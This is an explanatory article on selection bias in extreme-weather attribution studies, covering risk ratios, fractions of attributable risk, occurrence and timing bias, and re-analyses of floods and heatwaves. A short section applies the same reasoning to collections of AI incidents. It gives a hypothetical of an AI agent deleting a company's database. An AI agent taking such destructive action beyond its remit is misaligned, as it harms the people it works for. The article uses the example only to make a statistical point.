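# Selection bias from attributing only the extreme weather events and AI failures that occurred and drew attention

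## What is an attribution study, and how does an event come to be studied?

Extreme event attribution is the branch of climate science that estimates how much human influence on the climate has changed the chance or strength of a given kind of heat wave, flood, drought or storm. *Pathways and pitfalls in extreme event attribution* (van Oldenborgh, van der Wiel and colleagues, 2021) traces it to a 2003 proposal by the physicist Myles Allen. Allen suggested asking how much climate change had altered the probability of a disaster, rather than whether it had caused the disaster. A year later, a team led by Peter Stott published the first such study. It found that climate change had at least doubled the risk of a European summer as hot as that of 2003, when heat killed tens of thousands of people.

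Most studies since then have started the same way, with a recent disaster. Even if each study is sound, together they cover only disasters that occurred, left usable records and attracted attention, so they can give a false picture of extreme events in general. Collections of artificial intelligence (AI) failures have a similar problem.

### Two probabilities and their ratio

Clair Barnes is a statistician with World Weather Attribution (WWA), an international network of researchers that produces attribution studies within days or weeks of a disaster. She gave an example in a 2025 interview with Mongabay. Suppose 100 millimetres of rain fall on a river basin in three days. In any given year, the chance of a three-day total at least that high is 1% in today's climate and was perhaps 0.5% in a pre-industrial climate.

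The 1% is the factual probability (p1), the chance of the event in the world as it is. The 0.5% is the counterfactual probability (p0), the chance of the event in the same world without the cause under study, here human-made warming. Dividing p1 by p0 gives the risk ratio (RR), which some climate papers call the probability ratio, and here it is 2. An RR above 1 means the cause made the event more likely, and an RR below 1 means it made the event less likely.

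The same two probabilities give the fraction of attributable risk, FAR = 1 − p0/p1, which here is 0.5. Over a thousand years, there would be about ten such downpours in today's climate and about five in the old one, so half of today's downpours of this kind would not have happened without the warming.

FAR works poorly outside the middle of its range. If the two probabilities are swapped, as they might be for a cold snap, RR becomes 0.5 but FAR becomes −1, which makes no sense as a fraction. FAR also barely changes once p1 is much larger than p0. With p0 at 0.01%, raising p1 from 1% to 2% makes the event twice as common but raises FAR only from 0.99 to 0.995. FAR is also not a share of the blame, since warming and a natural swing such as El Niño can each have a FAR near 1 for the same drought. The US National Academies' *Attribution of Extreme Weather Events in the Context of Climate Change*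 (2016) preferred RR for these reasons. It added that pooling FARs across many studies gives a biased overview, because FAR cannot properly express a decrease in probability.

No one can measure rainfall in a world without warming, so p0 has to be inferred. Researchers at World Weather Attribution (WWA) fit a statistical model to past observations to estimate how rainfall over the wettest three days of the season has varied with the Earth's average temperature, then extrapolate that relation back to a pre-industrial temperature. Observations alone cannot separate the effect of warming from that of, say, deforestation in the same basin, so the team also uses climate models, in which it can change only the greenhouse gases. WWA's *Methods* page describes a last step, synthesis, which combines both lines of evidence into one estimate with a 95% confidence interval.

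### Why the odds belong to a class of events

Barnes's 1% is the chance of 100 millimetres or more of rain, not the chance of the particular storm that fell. A storm that matched this one in every detail would have a probability close to zero in either climate. Researchers therefore estimate the probability of an event class, meaning all events of a given kind and place at least as extreme as a stated threshold. They pick a measurable quantity X, take the value x0 that the real event reached, and estimate P(X ≥ x0) once for each climate. For the French floods of 2016, X was the highest three-day rainfall over the Seine basin between April and June, and x0 was the 2016 figure.

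A less obvious reason to avoid studying a single event is that the weather on the day was close to ideal for producing that extreme in the current climate. If a modeller holds all its details fixed and then cools the planet, almost any disturbance will make the event less likely, and the drop will reflect the move away from ideal conditions more than any effect of climate change. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues study broad classes of events partly to avoid this problem. In their method, the trigger event, meaning the event that prompted the study, supplies only the threshold, so the same calculation would work for a flood from long ago or an invented one.

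Defining the class of events still takes judgement, and the definition affects the result. Three days of rain as heavy as Houston's during Hurricane Harvey in 2017 had a return time of more than 9,000 years at a single station, but roughly 800 years for somewhere on the US Gulf Coast. For the 2003 heat wave, averaging over all of Europe and the whole summer gives a higher RR than using the ten hottest days in the places where people died, because averaging removes much of the natural variability and leaves the trend.

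The result also depends on the question researchers ask. After the Russian heat wave of 2010, one team called the event largely natural and another found a significant human influence. Both could be right, because warming had added little to the peak temperature but, in one set of model estimates, had made a heat wave of that size likely once in 33 years instead of once in 99, an RR of 3.

### From the weather to the headline

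WWA is a useful example because its members have published their reasons for choosing which events to study. They say rapid studies are meant to answer the public's questions, inform adaptation after the event, and increase support for cutting emissions by making climate change feel more immediate. None of these purposes requires a representative sample of the world's weather.

An event has to happen before anyone can study it, which excludes evidence about events that did not occur. England used to have occasional spring floods from melting snow, as in 1947, but has not had one recently. No attribution study reports that such floods have become much rarer, because no recent flood has prompted a study.

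The event also has to be measured. *Frontiers in attributing climate extremes and associated impacts* (2024), a review in a series commissioned by the World Climate Research Programme, describes thin station networks in many of the most vulnerable regions, records that exist only on paper, and gauges that floods submerge. When WWA tried to study the deadly 2023 floods around Lake Kivu, in Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, the five rainfall datasets it compared showed rain in different areas on different days, and the team concluded that it could not say anything about the event.

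An event must also be noticed before it can be studied, and heat waves often aren't. *World Weather Attribution's 10 years of rapidly disentangling drivers of extreme weather disasters* reviews the ten deadliest weather events since 2004 in an international disaster database, four of which are European heat waves. Europe is rich and comparatively well prepared, and most of the world does not routinely count heat deaths, so WWA thinks it almost certain that deadlier events elsewhere went unreported and unstudied.

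The choice of which events to study starts with the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre, which monitors disaster alerts and sends WWA's core team a notice, called a "trigger", when an event crosses a threshold. In 2021 van Oldenborgh and colleagues gave the threshold as at least 100 deaths, at least a million people affected, or at least half of the total population affected. For heat and cold, whose toll is hard to estimate in real time, the team used indirect measures such as record temperatures.

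Barnes says the team has adjusted the criteria over the years. Fortune (2025) gave examples of the 2025 criteria, which were more than 100 deaths, more than half of an area's population affected, or a declared state of emergency. The examples did not include the million-person threshold. *World Weather Attribution's FAQs* mention people affected, damage and emergency declarations, but give no figures.

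Every threshold favours some places over others. One based on economic loss would lead the team to study more events in rich countries, and one based on the number of people affected leads it to study more in India, China and big cities. Counting deaths brings in more events from poorer countries, where extreme weather does more harm to people and gets less news coverage.

In 2025, 157 events met the rule, and WWA studied 22 of them closely, about one in seven. The core team chooses among qualifying events at a weekly meeting, where it weighs its own capacity, the availability of local researchers and data, and whether it has studied the country before. Barnes says heavy media interest counts in favour of a study, because the team wants to contribute to the debate while it is going on. She adds that the team sometimes picks an event because nobody else is interested in it.

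A study of a chosen event may still be inconclusive. *National Academies' The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026), the news release for a report that updates the 2016 assessment, reports the highest confidence for extreme heat and cold and the lowest for events such as thunderstorms and tornadoes, which most global climate models do not simulate. RTÉ reported that 5 of WWA's 22 studies for 2025 were inconclusive, mostly for lack of weather data. In the other 17, the team found that climate change had made the event more severe or more likely.

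In the last step, WWA publishes its findings, before peer review. About a quarter of its studies later appear in journals. Some of the results it publishes give climate change no leading role. Singh, Arrighi and colleagues recount in *A protocol for vulnerability and exposure assessment in rapid extreme event attribution* that WWA found no significant increase in the likelihood of the 2019 to 2021 drought in southern Madagascar, and pointed instead to poverty, poor roads and crop pests. News outlets often report on the rapid studies, especially in the region where the event struck, largely because the studies come out so quickly. Barnes recalls that before WWA, studies went through peer review first and came out after everyone had forgotten the event.

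### Selection bias and its four forms

Selection bias is the systematic error that results from treating a sample as representative of a population when some cases were more likely to be included than others. The National Academies committee named four forms of it in event attribution, each arising at a stage of the process just described.

Occurrence bias comes from studying only events that happened. For example, English snowmelt floods that did not occur were never studied. This bias raises the average risk ratio (RR) across a collection of studies even when every researcher is impartial, and the committee thought it was the easiest form of selection bias to overlook.

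Choice bias comes from picking events whose cause the researcher already suspects. In an article on PreventionWeb, WWA's members say that they leave the expected influence of climate change out of the trigger criteria, and that they consider a finding of no effect just as useful scientifically. This guards against the team's own hunches, but does less to guard against other people's. Van Oldenborgh and colleagues concede that people ask about climate change most often when they suspect a positive connection. A team that gives weight to media interest will therefore choose events partly on the basis of that suspicion.

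Publication bias comes from publishing positive findings more readily than null or negative ones. The problem is worse here because, as the committee observed, climate scientists tend to read a result whose uncertainty range includes "no effect" as evidence of no effect, when it may only mean that the data were poor.

Type bias comes from favouring certain regions or kinds of event. In 2016 the clearest case was the concentration of studies on North America and Europe.

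The committee concluded that selection does not affect the validity of any particular result but causes problems when results are pooled. (Whether the event that prompted a study can distort that study's own estimate is a separate statistical question.) The *Bulletin of the American Meteorological Society* had been publishing yearly collections of attribution studies, with a summary table that let readers work out the share of events that showed human influence. The editors acknowledged that the studies did not represent any well-defined population, and the committee warned that tabulating such an ad hoc collection "could be severely misleading".

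Both critics and practitioners of attribution acknowledge the selection bias. The Breakthrough Institute's *Do Climate Attribution Studies Tell the Full Story?* describes a "cascade of selection effects" that biases the collective output of attribution studies. Members of WWA had already written that a set of such studies does not give an unbiased estimate for extreme events in general.

There are also good reasons to study an event because it was a disaster. A court deciding liability for one flood needs the RR for floods like that one, and floods that never happened are irrelevant to the case. An engineer may want to know how often a city should now expect a storm as bad as the worst in its records, as a benchmark for resilience. Public curiosity is a legitimate reason too. In all these cases, both the question and the answer concern only the chosen event.

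### AI incidents

Collections of AI failures can lead to the same mistake. An AI incident is a reported event in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. Some incidents involve misalignment, meaning the system pursued ends or took actions that its developers or users did not intend. That differs from misuse, where a person uses the system for a harmful purpose, and from plain error, such as a wrong date in a summary. A failure enters a collection in much the same way that a flood comes to be studied. It has to happen, somebody has to recognise it as a failure and record it, and then a journalist or the keeper of a database has to find it worth including. A false answer that the user believes never gets that far. Unlike a WWA study, which sets out to estimate p0, an incident report usually includes no such estimate. If an AI agent deletes a company's database, the report may prove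 that it did so without showing how often the company's own engineers would have deleted it in the same months of work.

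## Why does studying only events that happened raise the average risk ratio?

Occurrence bias would remain even if scientists studied every extreme event on Earth and published every result. If warming makes heat waves more common and cold spells rarer, there will be more heat waves and fewer cold spells to study. Studies will then find increased risk more often than decreased risk, even if the increases and decreases cancel exactly.

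### One hundred classes of event

The National Academies committee illustrated this with an invented climate of 100 event classes, spread across regions and types of extreme. Warming has doubled the yearly probability of 50 of them, from p0 = 0.02 to p1 = 0.04, and halved that of the other 50, from 0.04 to 0.02.

| | 50 classes made more likely | 50 classes made less likely | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
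| p1 (with warming) | 0.04 | 0.02 | |
| p0 (without warming) | 0.02 | 0.04 | |
| RR | 2 | 0.5 | |
| FAR | 0.5 | −1 | |
| Expected events a year with warming | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Expected events a year without warming | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The expected number of events is three a year in either climate. Warming has changed which extremes occur, but not how many.

Suppose that scientists study every event and get every risk ratio (RR) exactly right. In an average year they complete three studies, two with an RR of 2 and one with an RR of 0.5. After 30 years they have about 60 studies in which warming made the event more likely and 30 in which it made the event less likely. Anyone who counts them up will conclude that warming is making extremes more common in general, which is false in this climate even though all 90 studies are correct.

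(The committee actually printed six events a year, four of one sort and two of the other. With 100 classes the right figures are three, two and one, and it would take 200 classes or two years to get six. The ratio of two to one is the same either way.)

Real studies are less precise, and some are inconclusive, but the National Academies committee pointed out that this doesn't remove the imbalance. If a third of the 90 studies were inconclusive, regardless of the direction of the true effect, the remaining 60 would still split 40 to 20.

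Scientists in the climate without warming would also see three extremes a year, but two of the three would come from classes that warming makes rarer. If they used climate models to estimate how warming would have changed the odds of each event, two thirds of their studies would show a decrease. They would conclude that warming reduces extremes, and they would be just as wrong. Scientists in either climate can study only the events that happen there, and most of those come from the classes that climate makes more likely.

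### What determines the average

The committee's example ends with the count of studies. The averages and formulas below come from applying elementary arithmetic to that example, and the committee did not publish them.

Let s be the probability that somebody studies an event once it has occurred. Each event class then produces p1 × s studies a year on average, all with the same RR. Over a long record, the average RR among the studied events is

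average RR = Σ(p1 × s × RR) / Σ(p1 × s)

where Σ means a sum over all the classes. If s is the same for every class, it cancels. In the committee's example there are equal numbers of classes on each side, so one class from each side is enough for the calculation. The top line is 0.04 × 2 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.09, the bottom line is 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06, and the average RR is 1.5. A plain average across the classes, which gives each class one vote whether or not it produced an event, is (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25.

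Neither number is 1, which is the ratio of the total number of events with warming to the total without it. The average across classes is too high for a reason unrelated to which events occurred. Doubling a probability raises RR by 1, while halving it lowers RR by only 0.5, so equal and opposite changes don't cancel. Averaging on a logarithmic scale fixes this, and the average across classes is then exactly 1. But the logarithmic average over the events that occurred is still about 1.26, because two thirds of those events come from the classes that warming made more likely, whatever scale is used.

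The total would come out right if each class counted in proportion to p0, because p0 × RR is just p1:

Σ(p0 × RR) / Σp0 = Σp1 / Σp0

In a record of events that happened, each class has a weight proportional to p1 instead of p0. Since p1 is p0 multiplied by RR, this multiplies each class's weight by RR, so the classes with the highest RR gain the most influence on the average.

The size of the error is easiest to see when p0 is the same for every class. This is a natural case, because one way to define an extreme is by how rare it used to be, for example as the flood that a place could expect once in 50 years in the pre-industrial climate. With equal p0, the plain average of RR is also the true change in the total number of events. The weights in the record are proportional to RR itself, so the average over studied events is the mean of RR² divided by the mean of RR. The mean of a square equals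 the square of the mean plus the variance, which gives

average RR among studied events = mean RR + (variance of RR / mean RR)

The second term is the bias, and it can't be negative.

The same thing happens if you ask schoolchildren how many children are in their family. Suppose half of families have one child and half have three. The average family has two children, but three quarters of the children come from the larger families, so the average answer is 2.5. The excess of 1/2 is the variance of family size, 1, divided by the mean, 2, as the formula requires. The survey also misses families with no children, which is a separate problem.

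The size of the bias in the formula depends on how unevenly the cause acts across classes. If warming doubled the probability of every class, the variance would be zero and the studied events would give the right answer, 2. Suppose instead that ten classes were equally rare before warming, and that warming made one of them 11 times as likely and left the rest unchanged. The total number of events would still double, so the true ratio would again be 2. But that one class would supply 11 of every 20 events, and the average RR among studied events would be 6.5. A strong effect on one kind of extreme can therefore dominate the average RR of a collection that covers many kinds.

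So far s has been equal across classes, but choice bias raises it for the classes that people already suspect warming has made more likely. If researchers were twice as likely to study an event from one of those classes, four fifths of the studies in the committee's example would show an increase, and the average RR would rise from 1.5 to 1.7. The two biases multiply because researchers can choose only from events that happened. An impartial rule for choosing events keeps s equal across classes but does not remove p1 from the formula.

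### Keeping the negative values

A fraction of attributable risk (FAR) of −1 makes sense as an entry in a tally, even if it may be meaningless as a fraction. In a class with p1 = 0.02 and p0 = 0.04, two events would have happened without warming for every one that happens now. Each event that does occur therefore counts as −1, because warming has reduced the total by one event for each that remains.

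In an average year of the committee's example, the three studies have FARs of 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The average is 0, which is the true net change. This isn't a coincidence of the numbers. FAR is 1 − p0/p1, and each class enters the record in proportion to p1, so its contribution is p1 × FAR = p1 − p0. Over a long and complete record, the average is

average FAR = Σ(p1 − p0) / Σp1 = 1 − Σp0 / Σp1

The factor of p1 that inflates the average RR cancels the p1 in the denominator of FAR, so the average FAR equals the FAR for all the extremes taken together. Averaging 1/RR would work equally well, since FAR is 1 minus 1/RR.

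The trick fails if someone replaces negative FAR values with zero, and there is a legitimate reason to do so. The National Academies committee cites work by Hannart and colleagues on the probability of necessary causation, which is the probability that an event would not have occurred without the cause. Hannart and colleagues showed that this probability, which can't be negative, equals FAR when FAR is positive and is zero otherwise.

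With zero in place of −1, the average for the three events is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or one third. Of the disasters that happened, one third on average would not have happened without warming. But warming also prevented one event a year in this climate, and the truncated average leaves that out. Reading one third as the overall effect on extremes therefore suggests a large increase when there was no change. This is why the committee warned against pooling FARs.

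Some attribution researchers keep negative values of the fraction of attributable risk (FAR). Kay, Booth and colleagues, in *Flood event attribution and damage estimation using national-scale grid-based modelling*, examined the British floods of the winter of 2013 to 2014. They ran a river model on a large set of simulated winters with past greenhouse gas emissions and on 11 sets without them. For each stretch of river, they counted the share of winters in which the peak flow passed a threshold, with and without emissions, and calculated FAR from the two shares. They treated a negative value as a finding that emissions had reduced the chance of a flood that large.

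Signed FAR still requires a complete record, or at least one in which s is the same for every class. If researchers are twice as likely to study events from the classes that warming makes more likely, the average in the committee's example is 0.2 instead of 0. If they never publish the negative results, the average is 0.5.

It also needs a very long record when some classes have become extremely rare. If warming instead cut the probability of the second 50 classes from 0.04 to 0.0004, the expected number of extremes would fall from three a year to about two, and the true overall FAR would be about −0.49. But there would be about a two in three chance that none of those 50 classes produced an event in 20 years. In that case, scientists would have roughly 40 studies, all with an RR of 2 and a FAR of 0.5, even though extremes had fallen by a third.

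If one of the rare events did happen, its FAR would be −99, and that single study would lower the average FAR for the whole collection to about −1.9. The average FAR is correct over many centuries, but in almost any record that fits within a human lifetime it would be badly wrong, usually in the same direction as the average RR.

### Events that no longer happen

If warming makes a class of event impossible (p1 = 0), even an infinitely long record will not include it. Suppose the committee's original example had 25 more classes, each with p0 = 0.04 and p1 = 0. Without warming, they would add one event a year, for a total of four. With warming, the total would stay at three, so warming would have removed a quarter of all extremes. The record of studied events would be the same as before, and its average signed FAR would still be 0.

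Reweighting can't correct this, because it works by counting a study of a rare event more than once to make up for similar events that are missing, and that requires at least one study. The National Academies committee called classes of events with no studies the simplest example of occurrence bias, and gave them as the reason the literature has so few findings of events that have become much less likely.

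A class of events that has become only somewhat rarer, such as cold extremes, still enters the record occasionally. Cattiaux and colleagues, whose study the committee cites, argued that such extremes were becoming less likely even though Europe had a cold winter in 2010. Their results also suggested that the probability of the wind pattern behind the cold had not changed. In a warmer climate, the same pattern brings less severe cold. Studies like this one supply the negative values needed for the signed average, and a collection gains them only while cold spells keep occurring.

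England's snowmelt floods have declined further. There is no recent flood to select, so even completely objective criteria would miss the decline, as van Oldenborgh and colleagues note. People know these floods used to happen because they are in the historical record. They wouldn't know about an extreme that had a 1% yearly chance in the old climate, happened not to occur while anyone was taking measurements, and is now close to impossible.

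Researchers studying a different flood have estimated the change in England's snowmelt floods. In the autumn and winter of 2000, heavy rain flooded much of England. Kay, Crooks and colleagues (2011), in *Attribution of Autumn/Winter 2000 flood risk in England to anthropogenic climate change*, used a climate model to simulate the year from April 2000 to March 2001 many times. One set of simulations used the real concentrations of greenhouse gases, and four others used different estimates of the climate without past emissions. They then fed the simulated weather into river models for eight English catchments.

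For October to December, the middle estimate of FAR was positive in seven of the eight catchments, so emissions had probably raised the chance of flooding there, although the uncertainty ranges were wide and generally included no effect. The eighth catchment has very permeable ground, and a single year of weather was probably too short to give a representative answer for it. Over the longer season from October to March, floods from melting snow were less likely in the warmer climate, which offset part of the increase in floods from other sources.

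Friederike Otto, a co-founder of World Weather Attribution (WWA), used this work in a 2014 summer school lecture to show that warming doesn't make every event more likely. Her slides, *Probabilistic Event Attribution* (Otto, 2014), put two results from the same year side by side. The first is a 100% increase in the risk of the autumn 2000 flooding, which another team had estimated with substantial uncertainty. The second is a 40% decrease in the risk of "A flood that didn't happen" in spring 2001. Another slide deck with the same example, *The weather@home approach to event attribution*, names the river as the Don.

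A 40% decrease means an RR of 0.6 and a FAR of about −0.67. If only real floods had counted, the collection would have gained one entry for that year, with an RR of 2. Including the flood that didn't happen adds a second entry, with an RR below 1. The team could include it because the simulations covered the whole year, which let them count high river flows in any month, whether or not the real river had flooded. In a model, p1 and p0 are the shares of simulated years in which the flow passes the threshold, and one real year without a flood has little effect on either.

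Even so, the team chose to simulate that year because of the autumn flood. A systematic search would have to start from a list of possible extremes drawn up without reference to recent disasters, though this may not fully restore a representative estimate. It would also need models that can simulate the relevant processes. The snowmelt result, for example, depends on how accurately the model simulates snow.

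### A test with simulated droughts

A climate model provides the whole population of events, so researchers can measure how all the extremes differ from the ones a study might pick up. Patrick Brown, who wrote the Breakthrough Institute article on selection effects, measured this difference for drought using CESM2, a climate model from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research.

Brown measured drought by monthly soil moisture. For each place, he compared the intensity of a once-in-50-years drought in a pre-industrial simulation with its intensity in a simulation of the twenty-first century under a middling emissions scenario, SSP2-4.5. In this model, warming reduces the frequency and intensity of extreme drought in more places than it increases them. Brown then marked the places where a once-in-50-years drought occurred in the twenty-first-century simulation, reasoning that these droughts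 could plausibly have prompted an attribution study.

Warming made these droughts about 1% weaker across all locations, but 18% stronger across the locations where one occurred. Someone who saw only the locations where one occurred would wrongly conclude that warming strengthened these droughts overall.

The test isolates occurrence bias, because no journalist, funder or broken rain gauge affects which simulated droughts count. The result is also in the direction the arithmetic predicts. Brown measured changes in intensity rather than RR, but the weighting works the same way, because places where drought has become more likely contribute more droughts.

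The size of the gap is harder to trust. Brown mentions only one pre-industrial run and one twenty-first-century run. If these were the only runs, the one that supplied the droughts also supplied the estimate of how drought had changed. That would exaggerate the difference between the two groups, because a chance drought would both put a place in the sample and raise the estimate of drought intensity there.

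If two 50-year simulations both have no warming, about 64% of places in the second will still, by luck alone, have at least one drought as bad as their true once-in-50-years level. An analyst who estimates the intensity of extreme drought from each simulation will tend to find that drought has become worse in those places and milder in the other 36%. If the analyst then keeps only the places where such a drought occurred, the sample will show drought getting worse even though the climate hasn't changed.

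The result also depends on which climate Brown used to define a once-in-50-years drought, which the article doesn't specify. If he set each place's threshold from the twenty-first-century climate, every place would have the same p1, 2% a year, and places with worsening drought would be no more likely than others to enter the sample. There would be no occurrence bias, and the whole gap would have to come from chance and from using the same run twice. More plausibly, he used the pre-industrial climate, which would give every place the same p0 and let p1 vary. The result would then include real occurrence bias, plus an unknown amount of exaggeration.

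More simulations could separate the two. Modellers can rerun the same model under the same emissions with slightly different starting conditions, which gives the same climate with different weather. If they took the droughts from one run and estimated the change in drought from the others, a chance drought in the first run would not affect that estimate. Any remaining gap between all places and the places with droughts would then be due to occurrence bias, apart from sampling noise.

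## Does the trigger event distort the study's own estimate?

Brown's drought test may have used a single simulation both to select the places and to measure the change. An attribution study can have the same flaw, because the event that triggered the study is often also the last and largest value in the weather record that the researchers analyse.

Fitting probabilities to a weather record that ends with the trigger event introduces timing bias, which mainly distorts how rare the event looks. The effect on the risk ratio (RR) is usually smaller and harder to predict. The National Academies committee said that selection doesn't affect the validity of any particular result. That is incorrect for these fits, but it holds fairly well for probabilities counted in climate-model simulations, where the real event supplies only the threshold.

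### Stopping at the first extreme

Suppose you roll a fair die until the first six appears, then work out what share of your rolls were sixes. If the six comes on the third roll, the share is one third. If you repeat this many times, the share averages about 36%, although the true chance of a six is 17%. The average is too high because you always stop on a six. Ignoring the last roll doesn't help, since the share would then always be zero.

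Barlow, Sherlock and Tawn (2019), in *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules*, studied the same problem in flood records. In December 2015 the River Lune, near Lancaster in northern England, reached 1,740 cubic metres a second, the highest flow ever measured on a British river. Based on the yearly peaks from 1968 to 2014, a flow that high would be expected less than once in 1,000 years. Adding 2015 to the record changed the estimate, with the same method, to about once in 200 years. The UK spends £400 million to £500 million a year on flood defences, and its agencies review them after big floods, so a change like this in the estimate could lead them to build much more than they need.

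A flood's return period is the average wait between floods at least that large. If a flow has a 1 in 200 chance of being reached or exceeded in any year, its return period is 200 years, and that flow is the 200-year return level. A study that overestimates return levels underestimates the return period of a given flood, so floods of that size look more common than they are.

The jump on the Lune doesn't prove that the later estimate was biased. The estimate had also jumped after a flood in January 1995 and then stayed fairly stable at the higher level, which suggests the estimates before 1995 were too low. One river can't show bias, because bias is an average error over many records.

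For data with an exponential tail, the simplest case, Barlow and colleagues worked out the average error exactly. Suppose an analyst waits for the first value above a level whose true return period is k years. With ln for the natural logarithm, the estimated return levels are then wrong, on average, by these proportions:

event included: + [ln k / (k − 1)] × [k ln k / (k − 1) − 1]

event left out: − ln k / (k − 1)

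For k = 100, estimated return levels are about 17% too high when the event is included and about 5% too low when it is excluded. For k = 1,000, the errors shrink to about 4% and 0.7%, because a longer wait for the event adds more ordinary years to the record, which reduces the final extreme's influence on the estimate.

The size of the bias also depends on the stopping rule. Barlow and colleagues tried a second rule, in which the analyst stops when a value exceeds the k-year return level estimated from the data so far. Under this rule, including the event causes no bias for exponential data, and the bias was small in simulations with more realistic data. They expect real decisions to mix the two rules, which would put the true bias between the two results.

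### Correcting for the stopping rule

Researchers who estimate probabilities from observations often fit the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution to the highest value of each year. It gives the chance F(x) that a year's highest value is no greater than x:

F(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

The parameter μ sets the distribution's location, σ its spread and ξ the shape of its tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is long and has no upper limit, but if it is negative, the fitted distribution has an upper limit.

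An ordinary fit chooses the parameters that make the observed record as probable as possible. For a record of T yearly values, it maximises the likelihood f(x₁) × f(x₂) × … × f(x_T), where f is the probability density, a measure of how much probability the distribution places near a given value. This treats the length of the record as if it were fixed in advance.

Now suppose that the study took place because a yearly value exceeded some threshold η for the first time. The corrected, or conditional, likelihood makes two changes:

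- for each earlier year, f(x) becomes f(x)/F(η)
- for the last year, f(x) becomes f(x)/(1 − F(η))

Here F(η) is the chance that a year's value stays at or below the threshold η, and 1 − F(η) is the chance that it exceeds η. Every earlier value must have been at or below η, or the study would have happened sooner, so the correction compares each of those values only with others in that range. The last value must have exceeded η, so the correction uses only how far above η it was and no longer treats the exceedance itself as evidence that such extremes are common.

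In *Timing and spatial selection bias in rapid extreme event attribution*, Miralles and Davison (2023) brought this method from flood statistics to attribution and tested it on 1,000 artificial records of 200 yearly values each. The first 10 values represented historical data, the next 189 stayed below a threshold, and the last one exceeded it. They drew the values from a known GEV distribution, so they could compare each estimate with the true 200-year return level.

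With a long-tailed distribution, the ordinary fit overestimated the return level, and the error grew as the trigger event became rarer. Conditioning reduced the bias, whether or not the fit included the last value. Miralles and Davison recommend conditioning where possible, and otherwise leaving the event out. Their design somewhat favours conditioning, because every record ends with an extreme at a set time. But Barlow and colleagues let the waiting time vary, and under the fixed threshold they also found that ordinary estimates were too high and conditional ones had the least bias.

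The drawback of the correction is that it discards the information that no earlier year exceeded η. In simulations by Barlow and colleagues, the confidence intervals from the conditional fit varied greatly in width. When they corrected only the last value, the overall error was usually smaller, but the estimates were somewhat too low and the 95% intervals excluded the true value too often.

A statistician who thinks that all the evidence in a dataset lies in its likelihood would see no need to correct for the stopping rule. The rule changes the ordinary likelihood only by a factor that doesn't involve μ, σ or ξ, so the same data give the same best estimate whatever the rule was. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) explains that the rule affects how an estimator performs over repeated samples, but not inferences drawn directly from the likelihood. The case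 for correcting is practical. Flood agencies and attribution teams analyse one record after another, each just after an extreme, and the people who use the results need them to be right on average.

Even a corrected fit gives little information about how rare the trigger event was. In another set of simulations, with records of 50 to 100 years, Miralles and Davison found that estimates for an event with a true return period of 1,000 years could easily fall anywhere from 250 to 4,000 years. They advise against attaching a return period to a particular event, or at least against doing so without stating the uncertainty.

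### Three disasters analysed again

Miralles and Davison then re-examined three real disasters. In December 1999, flooding and a landslide devastated part of the Venezuelan state of Vargas. The rainfall record shows no long-term trend, so only the return period was in question. The ordinary fit put it at 464 years with the event and 1,207 years without it. The conditional fit put it at 882 years with the event, and that estimate changed little when they left the event out.

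The choice of data mattered about as much as the correction. The estimates above used every day with more than 12 millimetres of rain. When Miralles and Davison fitted only the wettest day of each year, the ordinary estimate that included the event fell to about 250 years.

Their second case was the 2016 heatwave in Phalodi, India. The public dataset has no series for Phalodi, so they used nearby Jodhpur, where the temperature reached 48.8 °C. The ordinary fit gave such heat a return period of 26 years in 1973 and 51 years in 2016, an RR of 0.51. The conditional fit gave 32 and 80 years, an RR of 0.40. By both estimates, such heat had become rarer, so studying a publicised heatwave doesn't always give an RR above 1.

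The evidence for a decline is weak, though. The 95% interval for the ordinary estimate runs from 14 to 150 years for 1973 and from 26 to 91 years for 2016. Miralles and Davison also warn that the slight downward trend may depend on three observations between 1940 and 1960.

The RR also doesn't isolate the effect of greenhouse gases, because it compares two years and includes everything that changed between them. Air pollution and irrigation both cool heatwaves in India, and van Oldenborgh and colleagues found that climate models failed to match the observed trends there partly because the models underestimated air pollution and left out irrigation. The researchers also found that Bikaner, another station near Phalodi, is missing about 30% of its data from the 1970s. Those gaps alone would make later extremes look about 1.4 times as common.

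The third case was the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, when the temperature at Portland's airport reached 46.7 °C. Miralles and Davison calculated the RR for temperatures above the previous record of 41.7 °C, comparing the climate of 2021 with that of 1951.

| Fit to the Portland record | RR at 41.7 °C | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, event included | 3.31 | 3.20 to 3.44 |
| Ordinary, event left out | 1.41 | 0.94 to 2.10 |
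| Conditional, event included | 3.77 | 3.68 to 3.86 |
| Conditional, event left out | 1.51 | 1.06 to 2.14 |

Adding one year to the record more than doubled the RR. A likely reason is that the extreme came at the warmest end of the record, where it steepens the fitted trend. Conditioning also raised the RR, but by much less. In Jodhpur, too, conditioning moved the RR further from 1. Correcting for timing bias did not shrink the estimated effect of the changing climate in either case.

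Miralles and Davison suggest that the RR is steadier than the return period because p1 and p0 come from the same fit, so an error that raises one tends to raise the other. Barlow and colleagues also fitted a trend for the Lune, and the stopping rule had almost no effect on that trend.

The intervals in the table may be unreliable. On a logarithmic scale, the interval for the ordinary fit is about 11 times narrower with the event than without it, and a single extra year can hardly add that much precision. Miralles and Davison used an approximation that makes the interval symmetric around the logarithm of the RR. Zeder, Sippel and Fischer (2023), in *Are return period estimates from observational records reliable for low-likelihood heatwave events?*, found that similar symmetric intervals misrepresent the uncertainty in GEV parameters and return levels.

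The return period of the 46.7 °C reading is even less certain. When the event was included, the ordinary fit gave 736 years and the conditional fit gave 1,830 years, with an interval from 183 to almost 17,000. Excluding the event made the ordinary fit's return period infinite, because the fit's upper limit was below 46.7 °C. At that temperature p1 and p0 would both have been zero, leaving the RR undefined. Other researchers' estimates of the 2021 heatwave's return period range from 200 to 100,000 years, according to *Comparing Local Versus Hemispheric Perspectives of Extreme Heat Events* (2023).

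Short records, as well as timing bias, can make such heat look impossible when the fit leaves out the event. *The Effect of a Short Observational Record on the Statistics of Temperature* (Zeder 2023) tested the usual method on climate-model simulations and artificial data. With short records, the method underestimated high return levels, so rare heatwaves looked rarer than they were. This bias has grown in recent decades as the climate has warmed. Leaving out the trigger event adds to it. Including the event biases the estimate the other way, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

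### Choosing the worst-hit place

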